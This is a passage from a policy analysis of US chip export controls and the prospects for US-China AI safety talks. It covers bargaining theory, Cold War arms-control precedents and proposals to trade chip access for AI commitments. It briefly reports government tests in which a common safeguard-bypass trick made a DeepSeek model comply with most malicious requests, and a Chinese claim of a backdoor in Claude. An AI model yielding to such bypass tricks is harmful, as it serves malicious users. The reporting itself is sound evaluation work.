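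The Entity List is one obstacle to Chinese participation in international AI talks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the Chinese safety association, has been on the list since 2025, and the Asia Society roadmap predicts that this will make its participation in official talks awkward. Triolo complained in 2025 that such listings were complicating attendance at international conferences. He also noted that none of China's leading AI companies had attended a meeting in Singapore that year on safety research priorities, but he did not say why.

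US export rules do not cover published research, so an American scientist can discuss a published safety test with a colleague from a listed laboratory. Sharing unpublished methods may require a licence, and two teams that wanted to test a model together would probably have to share some. Cautious university lawyers may also discourage conversations that the rules allow.

Contacts between experts have continued despite the controls. The Tsinghua collection records 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019 between the university's strategy centre and Brookings. Thorbecke counts a dozen informal discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. Xiao (2026) wrote in May, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, that such dialogues "have continued quietly", on subjects including loss of control and biological risks.

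Contact between officials is weaker. The Asia Society roadmap finds that US officials have not seriously engaged with China's safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended. No export rule required US officials to avoid those researchers.

### Should Washington avoid new restrictions before talks?

Xiao asks for less than Triolo does. In her September article, she asks both governments to protect a minimum of confidence, partly by avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue", but she does not make talks conditional on lifting the controls. She also criticises actions by both sides. She writes that American officials have raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies and reviews of Chinese models, and that a Chinese government database has reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, which led Alibaba to ban its staff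 from using it.

BIS ignored this advice in November, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead. Xiao was concerned with whether talks make progress, so the fact that this one took place does not refute her. It produced no common risk scale or reporting deadlines, as she might have expected. But the leaders had only an hour, and the agencies that would have to write such rules were barely ready, so the chip rule may have made no difference.

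Following her advice would usually do Washington little harm, since a few weeks' delay rarely matters to a control meant to last for years. However, news of a coming rule could leak, and Chinese buyers could stock up before it took effect. A bigger difficulty is how often the two governments meet. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and expect to meet again in December, with sessions of the AI dialogue due in between. If BIS had to avoid the month before each of these, it would have had almost no time to issue a major rule in the second half of the year.

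### A cause of refusal or a bargaining position?

Chinese complaints about chips may explain why Beijing holds back, or they may be an opening position in negotiations. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who heads the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in China before the May summit. He writes in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026) that they raised the same complaints in the same order: export controls, limits on remote access, then entity listings. They then asked to discuss "managed risk". The matching complaints suggest an agreed position, and the request suggests that the complaints were not a reason to refuse talks. However, Beall wants tighter controls and presents the meetings as proof that pressure works.

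Graylin, who is more sympathetic to Beijing, heard much the same two months later. Complaints about tariffs had faded, and the most common request was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its restricted lists. The request did not cover Huawei, China's leading chip designer, because the company had accepted that its listing was permanent. This suggests that the people asking had considered what they could get.

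Some developers in Shanghai told Graylin that a shortage of compute made them less able to test their models, and that Washington would supply more chips if it really cared about safety. The argument has some merit, since testing requires chips. But it also serves the interests of companies that want more chips, and Graylin found that most Chinese laboratories treat safety as complying with government rules.

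The 2024 Geneva meeting supports the bargaining interpretation. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes, much as McGuire does, that the Chinese delegation wanted the controls lifted. But he thinks China has since begun to take extreme risks more seriously, and cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for such risks.

In May 2026, China went ahead with AI talks without any public American concession on chip controls, which suggests that the controls are not the reason for its reluctance to accept AI rules. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that chip controls were notably absent from the Beijing summit, partly because China felt less need for relief. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) records that Trump first said the subject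 had not come up and then said it had. The Fudan paper still calls chips a "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity", so China's complaint about the controls may be genuine even though it did not decide the outcome.

Several Chinese scholars want cooperation to continue while the controls remain. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, writing in the same collection as Qi, says the two countries cannot do more on AI and nuclear weapons because the weapons are too secret, compliance is hard to check and the two sides distrust each other. He does not mention chips. He suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to join the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, and perhaps extending it to the most destructive conventional weapons. Chen Qi, also at Tsinghua, told People's Daily Online that competition between the two countries was understandable and that they could start with less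 sensitive subjects.

These scholars work at institutions close to the government, and Beijing likes to present itself as the side open to cooperation. Their articles are therefore better evidence of what Chinese experts can propose publicly than of what the army or the security ministries would accept.

### What would Beijing do without the controls?

China was expressing interest in international AI governance before the first chip rule, in October 2022. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), MIRI's collection of official and expert statements, dates such signals to at least 2017. MIRI, an American research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has a reason to look for encouraging signals. China kept making such statements after the rule, but they are easy to make.

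China's reluctance also predates the 2022 chip controls. By 2018 it had defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that a ban would hardly affect its armed forces, and in 2020 it refused to join the nuclear talks. But the years before 2022 are an imperfect comparison, because the United States had been restricting Huawei since 2019. No one had asked China to accept a burdensome limit on AI in those years either, so nobody knows how it would have responded.

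Without the controls, China would probably have signed much the same joint statements, since it accepted most of the civilian ones even with the controls in place. The Geneva meeting might have gone better without Chinese complaints about chips. On military AI, China would still have wanted to keep its options open and its systems secret. The controls could matter most for rules that require China to trust the United States, such as an exchange of unpublished safety tests. Chinese officials have other reasons to distrust Washington, but each chip rule has given them a new one.

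## Could a larger US lead make China more willing?

A larger American lead would probably get the United States better terms from China, but it might not make an agreement more likely. Rivals can agree on limits no matter who is ahead, as long as they have similar views about who would win without a deal and each expects the other to keep its word. A wider gap could convince China that it can't catch up, but it could also weaken the United States' reasons to make promises and China's reasons to trust them.

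### Maximum pressure

McGuire, who worked on the chip controls under Biden, makes the most complete case for widening the gap. He was the State Department's lead expert on US–Russia arms control during Trump's first term, and he expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as arms control. His argument has six steps:

1. Beijing's main fear about AI is falling further behind the United States. It worries less about terrorists or criminals misusing the technology.
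2. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, so Beijing distrusts the whole idea.
3. As long as China thinks it can catch up, and does not fear punishment for cheating, it will not accept and keep a limit that stops it from closing the gap.
4. Tighter export controls could widen the gap from eight months to 18 or 24, because Chinese developers depend on American chips that they buy, rent or smuggle.
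5. If the gap were wide and growing, and American AI seemed a grave threat to China's security, Beijing would want talks that put even modest limits on it.
6. China would then keep the agreement, because superior American models would help Washington to detect cheating and punish it.

McGuire rejects both loosening the controls in the hope that China behaves well and waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. He would rather Washington hold narrow talks on safety, with export controls off the agenda, while closing every loophole in the controls.

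China's nuclear history somewhat supports the idea that a country resists limits while it hopes to catch up. The forecast of an 18- or 24-month gap has less support. McGuire gives no calculation for it, and a gap in months can't grow faster than time passes. If Chinese progress stopped, the gap would take ten months to grow from eight months to 18. If Chinese developers continued at half the American pace, an 18-month gap would take 20 months to develop and a 24-month gap would take 32. If the campaign began in May 2026, the gap would reach those lengths in January 2028 and January 2029. Chinese developers could also keep learning from American models through distillation, which chip controls do not directly prevent.

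The extra months could matter a great deal if AI keeps improving quickly. McGuire regards AI models as the most powerful hacking weapons ever made, and writes that their capability doubles every four months. At that rate, a model eight months ahead of its rival is four times as capable, one 18 months ahead is about 23 times as capable, and one 24 months ahead is 64 times as capable. McGuire calls such a lead "an eternity in AI development", and these multiples illustrate why, but they are not measurements because hacking ability has no natural unit.

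The argument is least convincing about what happens once China agrees to negotiate. McGuire writes that any agreement today would be "impossible to verify", yet he expects a bigger lead to make cheating detectable. Better models might help American analysts search satellite images or break into Chinese networks, but he does not explain how they would reveal what a company was training in a closed data centre. He also says little about what China would gain. According to Domino Theory, he told Politico that a lead would let the United States develop the AI rules it prefers and then push China to adopt them. China might comply with them while it felt weak, but it would have no interest of its own in keeping them.

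### Does a lead leave time for safety?

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *2028* (2026), a policy memo from the same month. The company argues that a close race is itself dangerous because developers in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington stopped smuggling, offshore rental and the distillation of American models. It argues that tighter chip controls could also help limit distillation, because a developer needs a minimum amount of compute to do it effectively.

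Suppose that thorough testing and safeguards delay a new model by a year. A developer with an eight-month lead would lose it by doing all this work, while one with an 18-month lead would still be six months ahead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) formally models this logic as a race between several teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of ability and chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely a disaster becomes. Teams that are close together cut precautions to get past each other, but a team that is far ahead can take every precaution and still win.

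The same model shows a weakness in the memo. Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams make the race more dangerous, and a leading American developer's closest rivals are other American developers. Chip controls on China do not give Anthropic more time against OpenAI or Google. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, a few American laboratories are at the frontier. They would need rules of their own to slow down, and the lead over China would remove only one argument against such rules.

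Anthropic also thinks it matters who is ahead because Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It cites US government tests in which testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. A larger US lead would delay powerful Chinese models with weak safeguards, but it would not make them safer when they came.

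The company writes that the prospects for engagement with China are best when the United States has a large advantage, but it gives no example of this. Triolo, quoted by Domino Theory, objected that the memo does not explain how deeper engagement on safety would survive the diplomatic consequences of "sharper competitive denial".

ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes the timetable, pointing out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, whereas the memo is built around 2028. If there is no short, decisive period, an 18-month lead matters less, because China could spend the following years building its own chip industry and then negotiate from a stronger position.

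The company's commercial interest is especially direct here, because it accuses its Chinese competitors of distilling American models, its own among them.

### "Because we are in the lead"

Bessent made a shorter version of the argument during the Beijing summit in May 2026. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said the two countries could have "wholesome" discussions about AI "because we are in the lead", and doubted that they would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead. He may have meant that China was willing to talk because it was behind, or that Washington is comfortable talking only while it is ahead. His next remarks suggest that he saw the lead mainly as a chance to set the terms. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes him as planning to put in American practices and values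 and "then roll those out to the world".

Bessent was also describing the lead that America already had, so his remark doesn't support making it bigger. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models narrowed between 2025 and the autumn of 2026. China agreed to the incident channel that September and to the understanding on military AI in November. These were small commitments, and the gap may have had nothing to do with them, but they don't suggest that China becomes more cooperative as it falls further behind.

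There is better evidence that American models can frighten people in China. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Beijing agreed to new AI talks a month later. Mythos probably contributed to that decision, though the Chinese government had wanted such talks for years. A frightened government can also respond by building its own powerful models instead of seeking limits on them.

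### A bargaining example

Whether a lead helps depends on why rivals fail to agree. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments fight when war destroys things both sides could have kept by settling. He showed that, under very broad conditions, some settlement is better for both sides than fighting, even if one side is much stronger. He identified two main obstacles to finding one. First, governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff. Second, they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

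An AI race has the same structure if racing is risky for both sides. Take an invented example, which is only an illustration. Winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth 0. Racing also costs each side 20 in expected disaster, such as an accident or a war. If both governments believe that China has a 20 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth:

China: 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0

United States: 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60

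If they agree not to race, they avoid the disasters and can divide the full 100. China gains from any share above 0, and the United States from any share above 60. A split of 80 for the United States and 20 for China would therefore leave both better off. So would many other splits, all of which give the United States the larger share.

Now suppose that both governments are optimistic about winning. China puts its chance at 60 per cent, and the United States puts its own at 85 per cent. China then demands at least 40 and the United States at least 65. These demands add up to 105, so no division of 100 can satisfy both, even though racing would cost them 40 together.

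| Situation | China's estimate of its own chance | US estimate of its own chance | Least China accepts | Least the US accepts | Total | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree the US leads | 20% | 80% | 0 | 60 | 60 | yes |
| Both agree the race is even | 50% | 50% | 30 | 30 | 60 | yes |
| Both are optimistic | 60% | 85% | 40 | 65 | 105 | no |
| A wider lead discourages China | 50% | 85% | 30 | 65 | 95 | yes |
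| It also encourages the US | 50% | 95% | 30 | 75 | 105 | no |

When the two sides agree about the odds, a deal saves them 40 in total whether the race is even or one-sided. The lead only changes how they would divide the 100. In this example, disagreement about the odds prevents a deal whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 per cent.

The example supports part of McGuire's argument. If a wider lead cut China's estimate of its chances from 60 to 50 per cent and changed nothing else, an agreement would become possible. But American leaders would notice the wider lead too, so maximum pressure works only if it lowers China's estimate by more than it raises theirs. If their estimate of their own chances rose from 85 to 95 per cent, they would demand 75, and an agreement would again be impossible.

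Fear of American AI can also make a deal easier. Suppose that China expects losing to be a disaster worth −50. Even if it still thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, racing is now worth:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) − 20 = 20

In this example, China would accept 20 where it previously demanded 40, and the demands would add up to 85. The example puts numbers on McGuire's fifth step, but it assumes that the agreement would remove the danger. If a deal limited American systems only modestly, China would still be exposed to much of what it feared, so the deal would be worth less to China than the example suggests.

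### Can each side believe the other?

Governments could settle disagreements about the odds by revealing their capabilities to each other. They rarely do, because the information is valuable and both sides have reasons to mislead. Anthropic observes that Chinese claims that export controls are futile come mostly from officials and state media, while executives at Chinese laboratories complain of a chip shortage. It suspects the officials of trying to influence American policy. American companies can also win government support by exaggerating the Chinese threat. Openness carries a risk as well. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind can see how little caution it has to give up to win.

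Doubt about promises is harder to remove. Suppose the race is even, so China needs at least 30 to accept a deal, and the United States promises it 40. If China sees only a 50% chance that Washington will keep this promise, and expects to get nothing otherwise, the offer is worth 20 and China refuses. A wider lead makes this problem worse. McGuire expects American superiority to deter China from cheating, but nothing in his plan would deter the United States. An American president who no longer wanted the agreement could resume the race with the lead, and China would have few ways to retaliate with AI.

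Expected changes in strength can be dangerous even before anyone has signed an agreement. If Beijing believed that an eight-month gap was about to become 24 months, it would have a reason to act while it was still relatively strong, because Washington could demand better terms later, whatever it promised now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two obstacles to AI and concludes that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The standard precedent is Japan, which attacked the United States in December 1941, about four months after Washington cut off its oil and while it still had stocks to fight with. China depends far less on American chips than Japan did on American oil, and it would be attacking a nuclear power. The precedent is still a reason to doubt that a country under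 growing pressure will necessarily negotiate.

### Do adversaries give in to economic pressure?

Research on sanctions casts doubt on this strategy. The political scientist Daniel Drezner found in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that governments are most eager to sanction adversaries, although adversaries concede the least. An adversary expects more conflicts with the sanctioning country, so it worries more than an ally would that conceding will weaken it in the next dispute or invite new demands.

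The two Koreas illustrate the difference. In the mid-1970s, American pressure persuaded South Korea, which relied on US troops for its defence, to cancel the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. North Korea had been under much heavier US sanctions for decades. It froze its plutonium programme in 1994 only in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors, and it later built nuclear weapons.

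Drezner's finding allows for some concessions between adversaries. China and the United States could trade small ones, and in 2025 they suspended export controls against each other. But both expect to remain rivals for decades, so by Drezner's reasoning, Beijing would agree to a warning procedure much more readily than to a limit that affected the balance of power.

Sanctions also usually come with a condition for lifting them. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks, so China could not earn relief by accepting AI rules. His plan gives up that incentive and relies on China's fear of American AI.

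### What made the Soviet Union agree?

The Cold War is the main historical test, and McGuire himself draws on it, stressing the role of crisis. In his account, US–Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, and within a year the two countries had agreed to set up a hotline and partially ban nuclear tests. He adds that Chinese leaders have never been through anything similar.

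That history fits poorly with his own proposal. The United States was ahead in nuclear weapons throughout the period when, by his account, the talks failed, so a large lead alone did not persuade the Soviet Union to agree.

| Proposal or agreement | Nuclear balance | Recent crisis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | none | Soviet Union rejected it |
| Hotline and partial test ban, 1963 | US far ahead | Cuba, 1962 | signed |
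| SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | rough parity | none comparable to Cuba | signed |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | rough parity, weak Soviet economy | war scare of 1983 | signed |

In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, US representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control nuclear technology. The United States would give up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, because it did not trust the United States to disarm later. It rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The episode is an almost pure example of the commitment problem, and probably the closest parallel to an AI agreement offered from a position of overwhelming strength.

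By 1962 the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. The agreements of 1963, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty, show that a country that is far behind will sometimes accept rules. But the treaty allowed underground tests, so the Soviet Union could keep developing weapons, and it more than tripled its stockpile by 1970. Its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis made its leaders more willing to talk and more determined to catch up.

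Limits on the number of weapons came later. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and Kosygin refused. By the time formal talks opened in November 1969, the Soviet Union had almost caught up in long-range missiles. The talks led to the two agreements of 1972. This sequence fits the view that the weaker side accepts serious limits only once it has closed the gap. If Beijing thinks the same way, a larger US lead would postpone a limit on AI.

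The 1987 treaty is the best case for pressure. NATO began deploying new American missiles in Western Europe in 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. It returned in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. He faced a struggling economy and strongly wanted to reduce military spending. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Historians still disagree about how much of this was due to American pressure and how much to Gorbachev. The pressure also differed from what McGuire proposes, because the United States was offering to scrap the missiles that worried the Soviet Union.

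According to McGuire, Chinese strategists argue that Soviet arms control concessions in the 1980s weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. If they are right, a Chinese leader under the same pressure would have a strong reason not to do what Gorbachev did.

The Cold War rivals cooperated on some subjects regardless of who was ahead. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out that the two sides worked together to prevent unintended nuclear detonations. Neither side lost any advantage by doing so. The researchers also compared 44 American and Chinese documents on AI and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents date from before mid-2024, and similar wording does not commit anyone to anything. Still, McGuire also accepts that both countries want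 to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and it is hard to see why they would need a larger US lead before cooperating on that.

### Would a leading America still want limits?

Maximum pressure can produce an agreement only if the United States is still willing to sign one after it has pulled ahead. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that the AI industry slow down, and the reactions suggest that neither government would accept his terms.

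*AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, describes Amodei's three-stage plan. Companies would first accept outside safety assessments. The leading developers in democracies would then agree on common standards, and finally governments with different political systems would coordinate. Amodei wanted strict verification of any deal with China, and he wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead.

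On those terms, a larger lead would let the US be more cautious. If it were 18 months ahead, it could pause for ten months and still have today's eight-month lead. But the US would not need China's consent to pause, and China would gain little from giving it.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, complained that Amodei accepted the eventual need for cooperation with China while trying to widen the American lead. That description is fair, and it would fit McGuire's plan equally well. The ministry was responding to a businessman's personal essay, so its reaction shows how Beijing talks about such ideas in public, but not what it would accept in a negotiation.

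Trump rejected the slowdown for the opposite reason. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he said in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China. He used the lead as an argument against limits, as we would expect from the bargaining example when a government has grown confident of winning.

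Trump held to this position when Xi visited Washington later that month. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Xi sounded more open to boundaries in public. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) quotes him as saying that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Neither leader proposed a binding limit, so Trump may have been right that Beijing did not want one either.

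Trump approved the incident channel at that summit, but The Straits Times reports that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His administration will therefore accept procedures that don't set it back in the race. Another president might accept more. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes Trump and his allies as lonely in insisting that AI should accelerate without government ground rules, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind both supported some form of slowdown or oversight. But the next president would decide how to use a gap that takes until 2028 or 2029 to open, and Beijing can't know now whether that president would give any of it up.

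## Could Washington trade chip access for AI commitments?

The United States could offer China chips in return for AI commitments, but it has never done so. Since July 2025 the Trump administration has eased its controls on China three times, mostly in return for money or rare earths. Trading chips for AI commitments would be linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on concessions in another. The main difficulty is that either government can break its promises at any time, and nobody can recall chips after delivery.

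### Three proposals

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in January 2023. He began to doubt them in early 2025, when DeepSeek released an impressive model despite the controls. When he visited China a year later, academics and company executives brought up AI safety without his asking. In an interview with The Wire China, he proposed that both governments review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. The governments would also stop developers from publishing the weights of such models, because criminals could remove the safeguards and nobody could take the weights back. If necessary, Washington would loosen or remove the chip controls as a "sweetener".

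Mallaby would have Washington start talks with the controls in place and loosen them only as part of a deal. He does not say what would happen if China broke the deal. He also admits that he had only about 30 conversations in eight days, and that his Chinese translator saw little willingness in the Communist Party to do anything but accelerate.

Offering China something in return makes some sense, because Chinese companies win users abroad by publishing their models' weights and a ban on doing so would hurt them. But American developers would have to stop publishing weights too, and the Trump administration encourages open models. Chris McGuire, who debated the proposal with Mallaby on the podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, also expects a ban to raise free-speech problems in the United States.

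Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed a scheme for all countries. A new International AI Organization would certify governments, not companies. To qualify, a government would have to license three things:

- large training runs, for example those above 10²⁴ operations (the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs six times that)
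- the companies that carry them out
- data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips

Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips. A country that stopped enforcing the standards would lose its certification and the trade that came with it. Aviation already works similarly. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if its government does not meet international safety standards.

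Members might also have to write these trade restrictions into their own law before they could be certified. Governments often fail to punish a breach because each hopes another will bear the cost. Under this scheme, the punishment would be automatic unless governments acted together to stop it. However, Trager and colleagues warn that if a major market left, others might follow.

Under the scheme, certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, because export controls also depend on other considerations. China could meet every standard and still be refused an H200. It would have a better reason to join if it wanted to sell AI products to certified countries.

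The third proposal is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), whose title echoes Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with poorer countries, and together keep chips and cloud computing from countries that refused to join. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced hardware and software. O'Keefe also says a country should not be able to leave with the chips or model weights it has received, which suggests that members should share access to models more readily than hardware.

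O'Keefe would start with the United States and its democratic allies, and he leaves open whether China could join. He writes that if China built an independent chip industry, the scheme would be seriously weakened without China as a member. But by then, the threat to cut off China's access to chips would also have lost most of its force. Washington would have had more to offer Beijing several years earlier, when the members could more easily do without China.

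| Proposal | What China would get | What China would do | Order | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallaby | looser chip controls | review models before release, stop publishing powerful weights | talks, then an exchange | not specified |
| Trager and colleagues | trade in AI products, possibly chips | license large models, developers and data centres | certification, then trade | loss of certification and trade |
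| O'Keefe | chips, cloud access and shared benefits, if admitted | regulate advanced AI, help to deny chips to non-members | membership, then access | expulsion and cut-off |

### Who goes first?

If Washington delivers the chips first, China can keep them and drop its commitment, and if China acts first, Washington can refuse to deliver. China could also reverse some of its concessions quickly, for instance by publishing a model it had agreed to hold back, and the United States could not undo the release.

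Delivering the chips in stages would reduce the risk. Washington could, for example, agree to sell a million H200s in ten lots of 100,000 and check China's compliance before each one. Each lot would add about 5 per cent to the compute China had at the end of 2025. If China broke the deal after two lots, it would keep 200,000 chips instead of a million.

The threat of stopping deliveries weakens as the deal nears its end. In a deal for ten lots of chips, for example, each lot might be worth 1 to China and breaking the deal worth 3. After five lots, China would lose 5 by breaking the deal and gain only 3, so it would comply. After eight lots, it would lose only 2, so it would do better to break the deal. Washington could foresee this and withhold the eighth lot, but that would give China a reason to break the deal sooner.

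A deal with no final delivery avoids this problem. Chips age, so Washington could license newer ones each year for as long as China complied. That would amount to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) argue that export rules should focus on keeping America's total compute ahead, not on keeping China's chips a generation behind. A limit on total compute would also suit staged delivery, because negotiators could fix the size of each shipment without knowing which chips would be on sale.

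Renting compute would give Washington more control than selling chips. McGuire told Mallaby that if Chinese developers did all their work on American cloud services, the United States could "press a button and shut that all off". A halt to chip exports would take a few years to have the same effect, because the chips already in China would keep working. Mallaby asked how anyone would know which accounts to shut off, since they can be hidden behind front companies. A deal could require Chinese developers to register openly, though some might still rent extra compute in secret.

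The November 2026 rule on rented chips gives Washington a legal way to trade chip access for AI commitments. BIS could license data centres with Chinese customers on condition that those customers test their models for dangerous abilities, and withdraw the licence if they stop.

Beijing would dislike giving Washington the power to cut off Chinese developers' access to chips, since it has refused H200s partly to avoid such dependence. But it may prefer that Chinese companies rent chips abroad rather than buy them. The newsletter AI Central reports that Beijing told companies to restrict Nvidia purchases to their overseas operations, whereas the American terms required H200s to stay in China, so a company could hardly obey both. Foreign data centres would let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips while leaving the domestic market to Huawei.

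### Can either government keep its word?

A deal could collapse even if both leaders meant to keep it. The diffusion rule of January 2025 was the closest the United States has come to offering chip access with conditions on a large scale. A week before it was due to take effect, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the new administration intended to repeal it. Countries that had planned around its terms had to start again.

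Congress could also block chip sales that a president had promised if the AI OVERWATCH Act became law. The next president might cancel a deal too. When Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, Sullivan told The New York Times that "this decision is nuts", according to Brookings. People who share his opinion would probably advise a Democratic successor.

Trump's cabinet was divided over whether American chips should reach China when he travelled to Shenzhen, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, says officials in Beijing blame these divisions for the latest curbs. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), she advises China to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team, but a promise from them might not bind the others.

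Americans have similar doubts about China. Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador in Beijing, told PBS that China had not always met its commitments and that it had never made a full effort on fentanyl.

Congress could make a deal more durable by passing it as a law. A treaty would be even harder to abandon, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. The 2025 trade truce suggests an easier method. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year while China suspended its new rare-earth controls. Each could restore its measure if the other cheated, so neither had to trust the other much.

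The same method might work for AI if the United States offered something it could take back. Chinese contacts told the Asia Society's Alvin Graylin in July that they most wanted companies removed from American restricted lists. BIS could suspend some listings while China held back the weights of its most dangerous models, and restore the listings if China published the weights. Washington could also offer to pause new chip rules, since Garcia Herrero considers it very important for China to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". But smugglers could then use any new loophole until the pause ended.

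Such offers would also help with China's lack of interest in the H200. Beijing might prefer chipmaking machines or high-bandwidth memory, but these would help China make its own chips, so each sale would reduce the value of whatever Washington had left to offer.

Washington could not sell the most important chipmaking machines alone. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its allies together account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may ship its machines to China, and it would also have to agree to stop shipments after a breach. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures that restrain the most powerful members from acting alone. Trager and his colleagues point to existing supplier groups, whose members agree not to sell what another member has refused to sell. Either arrangement would make a cut-off more credible, but more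 governments would have to approve the original deal.

### What did the United States get for the H20 and the H200?

The record of actual concessions contains no Chinese commitment on AI.

| Easing | What Washington sought or received | Chinese commitment on AI |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales, July 2025 | rare-earth magnets, Chinese dependence on US chips, later 15 per cent of revenue | none |
| Affiliates rule suspended, November 2025 | suspension of China's new rare-earth controls, an end to investigations of US chip companies | none |
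| H200 sales, December 2025 | a 25 per cent tariff, a larger market share for US chipmakers | none |

Rare earths probably mattered most in 2025. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that China's export controls on them "spooked" the administration into a détente over technology. He fears the administration is giving up a long-term advantage for short-term stability. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that the administration's hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

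The H200 decision brought in even less. Nvidia had still sold no H200s in China by mid-May 2026, so the tariff had raised no money. The two governments agreed in May to hold AI talks, four months after the new H200 rule, but the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls had not been a major topic at that summit, according to Brookings. China had wanted such talks for years, and there is no sign that it agreed to them in exchange for access to the H200.

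AI safety competes with everything else Washington wants from China. In 2025 a contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* expected Beijing to demand looser technology controls in return for a deal on the video app TikTok. Ng reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". China had also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month. A gallium shortage soon causes trouble for American manufacturers, who complain to the White House, whereas few voters or companies would complain if China failed to test an AI model.

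### Does easing first give away the leverage?

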